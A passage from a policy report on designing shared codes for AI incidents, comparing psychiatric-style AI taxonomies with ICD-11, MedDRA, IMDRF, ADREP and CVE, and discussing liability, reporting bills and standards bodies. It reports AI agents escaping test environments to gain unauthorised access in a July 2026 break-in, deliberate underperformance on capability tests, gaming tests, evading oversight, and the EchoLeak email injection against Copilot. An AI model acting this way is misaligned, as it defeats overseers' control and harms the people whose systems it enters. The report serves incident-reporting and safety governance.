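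- Some descriptions gave the answer away. One described a "malicious twin persona", and one of its three options was a disorder that "spawns a malicious 'evil twin' persona".

The pilot also included failures that seem to need no psychiatric diagnosis. In one, a caching error let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. In another, faulty trading software cost the firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012. *Psychopathia Machinalis* defines its disorders as going beyond simple bugs, so it is unclear why these cases qualify.

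A bigger problem is that the taxonomy borrows psychiatry's vocabulary without DSM-III's main advantage, definitions meant for cases where the cause is unknown. The taxonomy requires each disorder to have a plausible and distinct cause. For example, it separates "Parasymulaic Mimesis" from "Personality Inversion" partly because a model learns the first by imitation, while the second emerges as a new persona. A coder who doesn't know the cause may therefore be unable to choose between them.

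### Labels that suggest an inner life

Another objection is that psychiatric labels imply a state of mind that nobody has demonstrated. In 2022 Google's chatbot LaMDA told an engineer that it was afraid of being turned off. The pilot included "Existential Anxiety" as an option for this case. A coder can confirm that the chatbot wrote the words but not that it was anxious.

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets out the evidence needed to claim that a machine's state matches a psychiatric one. That evidence must cover what caused the state, alternative explanations, and which human process the state corresponds to. Much of the research on emotion in language models induces the state with a story, an instruction or a character to play, so the model may only be continuing the text. States that arise from what happened to the machine, with no text describing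 them, are rare.

*Psychopathia Machinalis* describes its framework as "analogical, not literal", and *M-CARE* has a similar disclaimer about terms such as "delusion". Such analogies can help people notice patterns, but *Machine Mirages* (2025) warns that without precise definitions they lead to ambiguity and anthropomorphism. The disclaimers are also easy to lose, since a regulator's annual table would show the label "Existential Anxiety" and a number without the explanation that the term is an analogy.

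Describing AI systems in human terms can also shift responsibility away from people. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* argues that such language in policy reinforces the misconception that AI systems act independently of the people who design and deploy them. If a company reports that its model "had a delusion", readers may not ask who wrote the model's instructions.

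Plain descriptions of behaviour avoid most of this. The code "Stated a fear of shutdown" is as easy to count as "Existential Anxiety", and it remains correct whatever researchers learn about machine minds.

### Behaviour first, cause later

*M-CARE* offers the best argument against coding by behaviour. Seventeenth-century doctors classified fevers by their timing, so they grouped malaria, typhoid and endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining), which need different treatments. Two models that give false answers may likewise need different repairs, one to its training data and the other to its instructions. *M-CARE* therefore groups cases by mechanism.

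But its own cases show how rarely anyone has established the mechanism. It grades evidence on four levels:

| Level | Evidence | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's own account, or an anecdote | 8 |
| 2 | Structured observation with partial controls | 11 |
| 3 | A controlled experiment | 1 |
| 4 | A controlled experiment that another group has repeated | 0 |

All eight level 1 cases come from the same AI agent. In one, it reported receiving 76 ambiguous instructions over 30 days. It never asked for clarification and interpreted only 54% of them correctly. *M-CARE* attributes this to training that rewards models for seeming competent, an explanation the agent also suggested. If that explanation is wrong, the case is in the wrong category, but a code for "acted on an ambiguous instruction without asking" would still be right.

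The draft code could follow DSM-III by defining failure modes as acts, and add a provisional axis for causes based on Ezell and colleagues' factors. Suppose that C1 is training, C2 is the model's instructions, settings and surrounding software, C3 is the task, C4 is the tools and C5 is the information the system received. The entry for the July 2026 break-in would then have changed like this:

| Stage | Failure mode | Cause | Reason |
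|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice, 16 July | F3p | CZ, not yet investigated | Nobody had identified the models |
| OpenAI's announcement, 21 July | F3p | C2i | OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals |
| After METR's investigation | F3e | C2i + C3i | Many of the tasks were probably impossible |

The failure mode is unauthorised access (F3) throughout, so the incident would have been counted in the right category from the first day. The database should date each answer about the cause and keep the earlier ones, so that readers can see what investigators believed at the time.

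This arrangement goes further than ICD-11's model for harm from health care, which coders can use only if somebody has documented a causal link. With a separate axis, a coder can record a suspected cause without asserting it. Researchers could also search for one cause across many failure modes, which would be difficult if the definition of each mode included a theory of its cause.

A partly empty axis can mislead, however. Suppose coders record 100 break-ins by AI agents and can establish the cause of 40, of which 30 resulted from a badly configured test environment. The true number with that cause could be anywhere from 30 to 90 out of 100. The 75% share among the known cases may not hold for the rest, because developers may find configuration mistakes more easily than flaws in training, or be more willing to admit them. A published table of causes should therefore always include the number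 of unknowns.

Coding by behaviour also can't help when the failure has no visible act. If a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities, observers see only a low score, which a less capable model would also get. *Psychopathia Machinalis* calls this "Covert Capability Concealment". Such a case would enter a database only if an investigator found that the same model did much better under other conditions. Coders therefore can't leave the question of intent for later, because there is no incident to code until someone answers it.

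## What makes competing organisations use the same incident codes?

A well-designed code won't help anyone compare AI companies unless the companies use it. In medicine, aviation and software security, competitors already describe failures with shared codes. Some use them because the law requires it, some because they need the codes to get paid, and some because a shared name saves them work. These reasons affect how the codes are designed and how far anyone can trust the records.

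### Payment and the ICD

Governments use the ICD because WHO's rules commit member states to using it for statistics on deaths and diseases. Hospitals often have a more direct reason, because they need the codes to get paid. Since 1983 Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, has paid most hospitals a fixed price per stay. The price depends on which group of similar cases the patient belongs to, and the ICD codes largely determine the group. A hospital is paid more for a patient with pneumonia and a major complication than for one with pneumonia alone.

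Paying hospitals by code gets the records coded, but it also gives hospitals a reason to exaggerate how sick their patients are. The economist Leemore Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, studied a 1988 reform that caused large price changes for 43% of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, a practice known as *upcoding*. Dafny found little evidence that they treated these patients more intensively. A statistician relying on the codes might have concluded that patients had become sicker.

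AI developers would have the opposite incentive, since nobody pays a company for having incidents. If V3 in the draft code (lasting harm) triggered an investigation and V2 (a loss that takes substantial work to repair) didn't, a company in OpenAI's position would have a reason to choose V2 for an event like the July 2026 break-in. A coder could defend either code for such an event. Regulators could limit this incentive by tying penalties and deadlines to facts that an outsider can check, such as whether anybody died.

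### Ready-made terms for drug reactions

Drug regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which comes from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body that brings together regulators and the drug industry. *Determining correspondences between high-frequency MedDRA concepts and SNOMED* (Nadkarni and Darer, 2010) explains that a US manufacturer that hears of a suspected side effect must report it to the Food and Drug Administration, and that MedDRA is the standard vocabulary for such reports. A permanent maintenance organisation updates it twice a year. Drug companies fund much of this work through subscriptions, while regulators get MedDRA free.

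MedDRA has five levels, from broad groups such as heart disorders down to individual phrases. The FDA records reactions at the fourth level, which had about 18,000 "preferred terms" when Nadkarni and Darer studied it. These terms are all ready-made, so a reporter can choose one for an increased laboratory result but can't build one from the name of the test and the word "increased".

This loses some detail. "Diphtheritic myocarditis", an inflammation of the heart, is one level below "diphtheria", so it appears in the FDA's public data only as diphtheria. Ready-made terms can also be nonsensical. MedDRA had terms for "low" levels of lead and cyanide, whose normal level in the body is zero, although nobody seemed to use them.

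MedDRA's designers could have let people build most terms by combining simpler concepts. Nadkarni and Darer took 645 common adverse-event terms that had no recorded match in SNOMED CT and tried to express them with SNOMED CT concepts. They matched 195 to a single concept and 404 to a combination of two or three, and could not express the other 46.

But regulators have a good reason to prefer ready-made terms. They look for side effects by counting how often each drug appears with each reaction. If one company reported a reaction as a single term and another built it from two parts, the cases would be split between two entries and the warning might come later. The same reactions also recur often. In the FDA's data, 2,871 of the 10,304 terms in use accounted for more than 95% of 1.19 million records. A ready-made list suits events this repetitive, but nobody yet knows whether AI incidents repeat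 as much.

### One device failure on seven lists

Medical devices are the closest precedent for AI, because competing manufacturers have to report how their own products failed. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, publishes codes for these reports. European reports of serious incidents must include its device-problem codes, according to Casus Consulting (2026). Citeline's *Adverse Event Codes From IMDRF Now Used By FDA's eMDR System* reports that the FDA's electronic reporting system also accepts IMDRF codes.

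The guide *Considerations for the selection of IMDRF Adverse Event Terminology* (IMDRF, 2026) explains the method. Every report should have at least one code from each of the seven lists. In one example, a surgeon removes an implant because its battery has run down too early, and the manufacturer later finds that a faulty capacitor had made the device use too much current.

| List | Question | First report | Final report |
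|---|---|---|---|
| A | What problem did people observe? | Premature discharge of battery (A070504) | Unchanged |
| G | Which component was involved? | Battery (G02002) | Capacitor (G0201201) |
| E | What symptoms did the patient have? | Insufficient information (E2401) | Any symptoms since established |
| F | What were the consequences for the patient? | Surgery to remove the device | Unchanged |
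| B | How did the manufacturer investigate? | Not yet determined (B21) | Testing of the device |
| C | What did it find? | Results pending (C21) | Electrical or electronic component problem (C0201) |
| D | What did it conclude about the cause? | Not yet available (D16) | Component failure (D02) |

The guide itself gives the codes for the observed problem, the components and the final findings. The other entries follow from its general rules.

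This is multi-axial coding of product failures, and it already has several features an AI code would need. List A covers what people observed, and IMDRF wants its terms to be "factual and not speculative". The code for the observed problem stays the same in later reports unless it was entered by mistake or new facts about the event emerge. Causes have their own lists, where a manufacturer can record that the cause is still undetermined instead of leaving the entry blank. There are also separate codes for "not enough information" and "no suitable term", like ICD-11's two residual categories.

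The component list shows why competitors need common codes. If three manufacturers bought capacitors from the same supplier, each might see only a few early battery failures. A regulator that searched all their reports for A070504 with G0201201 could find the pattern.

When a report on a device lists two problems and two components, the method's separate codes don't show which component caused which problem. IMDRF leaves this to the designers of reporting systems, and says they should make it easy to link component codes to the others. ICD-11's clusters and SNOMED CT's braces record such links within the code.

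### How well the lists fit AI devices

Some failures of AI devices fit the existing lists easily. If a program reports a tumour on a healthy person's scan, "false positive result" (A090804) is as accurate as it would be for a faulty blood test. But the code doesn't show that AI was involved, so a regulator who wants to count AI failures first has to know which products contain AI.

The forum has started to give guidance on such cases. One of the guide's 20 worked examples is an AI system that fails when analysing chest X-rays. The lists have changed less. IMDRF's release notes (2026) show that the 2026 edition revised 43 device-problem terms but added none. Of the 40 new terms across all seven lists, 28 are for patients' symptoms and conditions.

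Causes are the harder part. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports on AI devices and concluded that the existing system is not enough to assess their safety. One difficulty is that an AI tool can become less accurate as a hospital's patients change, without any single event to report. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in AI reporting laws, which assume that harm comes in separate events. More codes wouldn't solve this, because there would be no report to code.

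### Aviation and software security

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains a taxonomy called ADREP for accidents and incidents. European law requires airlines, manufacturers and staff such as pilots to report certain kinds of event, normally within 72 hours. It also requires the databases that store these reports to be compatible with ADREP. The European reporting system, ECCAIRS, uses ADREP's fields and lists.

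An ADREP record has separate fields for details such as the aircraft and the phase of flight, and it describes what happened as a sequence of events. An accident can also have more than one category, so if an engine fails and the pilot then loses control, both categories apply. The July 2026 break-in would be easier to record this way than with ICD-11's model of one harm, one cause and one mode, because failed isolation came first and unauthorised access followed. As in other schemes that allow several answers, the category totals add up to more than the number of accidents.

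Aviation also protects people who report. European rules forbid employers from punishing staff for what they report, except in cases such as gross negligence. Gomez and colleagues note that ICAO's rules require no-blame investigations of near misses.

Software companies use two lists for security flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known flaw a number, and Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) arranges types of flaw in a hierarchy. EchoLeak, which let an attacker's email extract data from Microsoft's Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. Like an incident number in the draft code, this number identifies the flaw without describing it. The description comes from CWE, which since 2024 has included a type for text that manipulates a language model's instructions.

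Most software companies have no legal duty to use CVE numbers, but their customers need to know whether two warnings concern the same flaw. Hundreds of organisations, including Microsoft and Google, can assign these numbers to flaws in their own products. A shared number would also have helped in July 2026, when Hugging Face could have published one with its notice and OpenAI could have cited it five days later.

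But a convenient design isn't enough to get organisations to use the same codes. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) also numbers AI flaws and has a taxonomy for them. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, found only 40 vulnerabilities on its website, all from 2022 and 2023, and 10 reports, two of them from 2025. CVE published about 40,000 entries in 2024 alone. A security team uses a CVE number to check which of its machines need repair. AI developers usually repair a model on their own servers, so fewer people need a common name for what was wrong with it.

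### Fixed questions and ready-made answers

| System | What it describes | Main reason to use it | Who maintains it | How details combine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-11 | Diseases, injuries and their causes | National statistics; payment in many countries | WHO | Coders join stem and extension codes |
| MedDRA | Drug reactions | Drug regulators require it | International Council for Harmonisation | Ready-made terms only |
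| IMDRF | Device failures | Device regulators require or accept it | A working group of regulators | Ready-made codes from seven lists |
| ADREP | Aviation accidents and incidents | Aviation law | ICAO | Fixed fields and a sequence of events |
| CVE and CWE | Software flaws | A common name saves work | MITRE, a US non-profit, with government money | A number plus one or more types |

Only ICD-11 gives coders rules for combining codes into long descriptions. In the other systems, the fields on the reporting form determine how the codes fit together. This is true even of MedDRA, where a drug report has separate fields for the drug, the reaction and the reason the patient took the drug. The reporter fills each field from a ready-made list and never has to decide how the answers relate.

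That arrangement helps when companies report on themselves, because a missing answer would be obvious on a form with fixed questions. Hospital coders in China's ICD-11 trial often left out optional parts, presumably by accident, but a manufacturer might deliberately leave out an embarrassing one. The draft AI code already requires an answer on every axis, so its designers could turn it into a form and let software add the slashes and ampersands. They would still need a way to link answers when an incident has several failures.

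### The same record in court

A company needs an honest record of what went wrong to make its product safer, but anyone suing the company wants the same record. At a May 2026 workshop on AI incident management held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), McGregor said that "the duality of safety data and product liability" makes it politically difficult to collect data on accidents and malfunctions.

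McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives the argument in more detail. A person has to show harm to sue for damages, and an incident report records harm. US courts can order a company to hand over these reports. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. McGregor believes this is why companies, which know most about their failures, are so reluctant to document them. After eight years, the network of shared databases he had hoped for hasn't appeared.

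Codes could make companies more nervous, because a lawyer who obtained a coded database could find every earlier incident of the same kind within seconds and argue that the company had known about the danger. But a code for an observed act reveals less than an email in which an engineer guesses at the cause. A developer could enter "unauthorised access" on the first day and leave the cause as "not yet investigated", as medical device makers can.

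Medical device makers report incidents even though they face lawsuits too. Reporting is largely mandatory for them, and US rules provide that a report isn't an admission that the device caused the harm. AI developers have some legal duties to report serious incidents in California, and will later have some in the EU, but they don't routinely code incidents as device makers do.

A bill in the US House of Representatives, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would combine a duty with much stronger protection:

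- Developers of designated models would have seven days to report certain events, including attempts by a model to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access.
- Nobody could use the report as evidence against the developer, or demand it during a lawsuit.
- Governments couldn't use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it, except to enforce the act itself or to respond to a risk to public safety or national security.
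- A developer that broke the rules could face a penalty of up to $2 million, and each further day would count as a separate offence.

The protection covers only the report, so a victim could still sue over the incident with evidence from elsewhere. But the bill would also exempt reports from freedom of information laws, and it provides for notices to congressional leaders rather than to the public. Outsiders could not then compare companies, whatever codes the reports contained. Congress could instead publish the coded answers and keep the written account confidential. That would give lawyers some leads, but not the engineers' explanations.

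The bill limits enforcement because learning from incidents conflicts with punishing those responsible. Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine industries and found few systems that try to do both. Companies withhold information if disclosing it can lead to a fine. Wei and Heim suggest a separate system for each purpose. If both systems used the same codes, a regulator could compare what companies admit in confidence with what victims report.

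McGregor suggests that a company's lawyers could instead turn each incident into a new engineering requirement, worded so that it doesn't add to the company's liability. This might well make products safer, but a requirement such as "block outgoing traffic from test environments" gives a regulator nothing to count, and a competitor wouldn't learn that an incident had prompted it.

He advises governments to begin with security incidents, which he defines as cases where the AI system is the target, because companies already cooperate on security. The July 2026 break-in shows a limit of starting there, since the AI systems were the attackers. An ordinary cybersecurity report could cover what happened to Hugging Face, but OpenAI's account of why its models left their test environment would have to wait for a later stage.

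### Nobody maintains the list

A code needs an organisation to answer questions, correct mistakes and decide on new terms. The device codes were already well established, but in one year of work on the 2026 edition, IMDRF (2026) received 380 requests for changes and accepted 128. As a result, it added 40 terms, revised 171 and retired four. In the same year, a joint group mapped the two broadest levels of the device-problem list to MedDRA so that regulators can compare reports on drugs and devices.

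Even a successful system can have funding problems. Software companies around the world depended on CVE, which had a single funder, the US government. In April 2025 the government extended MITRE's contract to run CVE less than a day before it was due to expire.

No organisation does this job for AI incident codes. Several have instead worked on common fields, mostly starting from the OECD's 29-criterion form. The OECD asked the joint AI committee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC to turn the form into a standard. Work on the standard, ISO/IEC 25870, began in July 2025. Garris reported at the NIST workshop, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, that the working draft had 36 fields and a target date of October 2027.

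The standard will leave out much of what made device makers use the same codes. According to Garris, it won't cover who has to report an incident, when or to whom, or who should run the reporting system. ISO normally reviews its standards every five years. That may be often enough for a list of fields, but a list of failure modes would probably need revising every year.

The European standards body ETSI moved faster, publishing a format for AI incident records in March 2026. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) has fixed lists for harm, severity and autonomy, and uses the UN's industry codes. Like the OECD's form, it has no list of failure modes and leaves the model's part in an incident to be described in free text.

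ETSI took its structure from the OECD, yet the two already differ after about a year:

- The OECD's severity scale ends with "disaster". ETSI's list omits it and contains "incident" twice.
- The OECD has one type of harm for the public interest and critical infrastructure. ETSI has two.
- The OECD offers "overreliance or intentional misuse" as a link between the system and the incident. ETSI's version has "and" in place of "or", so a strict coder would use it only if both were present.

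The severity list seems to contain a copying error, which a maintainer could correct in minutes. Until someone does, a company that follows ETSI's format will have to type "disaster" as free text, and a search of the fixed answers won't find it.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its slides for the May workshop, *AI Incident Management*, describe two planned projects. One would update cybersecurity guidance for attacks on AI. The other would recommend how to respond when AI malfunctions or people misuse it, with particular attention to national security and public safety. The break-in would belong in the second project, but the airline chatbot's wrong refund rule might not belong in either.

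Another bill would give NIST a larger role. The *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have the agency bring companies, researchers and others together to define terms such as "failure mode", develop taxonomies and set up a national database of AI flaws. All reporting would be voluntary. The bill comes closest to creating a maintainer, but it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new members take their seats in January 2027.

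For now, the AI Incident Database contributes the most in practice. Krawczyk and colleagues found that nearly all its records include the basic fields, such as the date, the system and the parties harmed, but volunteers fill in the optional taxonomies inconsistently. In 2024, when the database had more than 750 incidents, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 with CSET's harm codes and 188 with GMF's codes for goals, methods and failures.

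### Compulsory codes or voluntary ones?

The best argument for compulsory codes is that companies left to themselves measure different things. Gomez and colleagues compare two figures that developers published about psychological harm. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Anthropic found "severe disempowerment potential" in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the Claude interactions it studied. Although the numbers look similar, nobody can use them to tell which product is safer, because one is a share of users, the other is a share of interactions, and the two conditions only partly overlap.

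Competing banks had a similar problem with losses from fraud and failed systems. An international agreement called Basel II gave them shared categories for these losses. Gomez and colleagues point out that regulators could monitor such losses against agreed limits only after banks started reporting them in the same categories.

Voluntary reporting also penalises honesty, because a company that codes every incident will appear more dangerous than one that codes only a few. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* warns that raw counts mix up how willing people are to report, how widely they use a system, and how often it does harm. A legal duty to report would reduce differences in willingness, but a regulator would still need figures on use to tell whether a high count reflects wide use or frequent harm.

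Supporters of voluntary or multiple schemes reply that AI is too varied for one list. McGregor counted more than 100 organisations that collect relevant data, on subjects from child safety to software flaws. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) describes a basic difference between what safety specialists and security specialists need to know, and predicts that those needs will keep changing. It therefore proposes a decentralised network in which each group can publish its own kind of record for others to find. Those records could still use different categories.

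Slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading AI developers, warn against information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger reporting duties. A company might not tell a competitor about a near miss if doing so meant it also had to tell the government. Compulsory schemes also tend to cover only the worst incidents; a law that applied only to deaths, for example, would never have produced a code for the airline chatbot.

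Aviation suggests that having several reporting channels doesn't require several code lists. Wei and Heim note that the US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of worker. They also cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the regulator's records. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. The additional channels improved the data because they fed into one database.

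The device regulators also let manufacturers combine common codes with private ones. IMDRF tells those that need more detail to create their own terms under its existing ones. A maker of insulin pumps can track ten kinds of battery failure internally and report all of them as A070504. An AI developer could likewise keep its subcategories of "gaming a test" private and report only the broad code. This answers most of the argument for having several lists, except where two groups disagree about the broad categories.

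Agreement on those categories is closer for some axes than others. A government could reasonably make codes for harm, industry and system compulsory soon, because usable lists exist and an outsider can check many of the answers. Codes for failure modes need a trial first. If a law fixed an untested list, companies would have to use categories that coders can't apply consistently, and changing them might take another law. The law could instead require the current edition of a list and leave revisions to a maintainer, much as WHO's members agree to use the ICD without voting on each code.

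Governments could also start requiring the codes without a new law. McGregor points out that they use a great deal of AI and so have their own reasons to collect reports of its failures. A health service or tax office could write the codes into its contracts, and suppliers that wanted the work would have to use them. However, contracts would cover only products that governments buy, and most of the agents in the July 2026 break-in ran on a model that OpenAI hadn't released to any customer.
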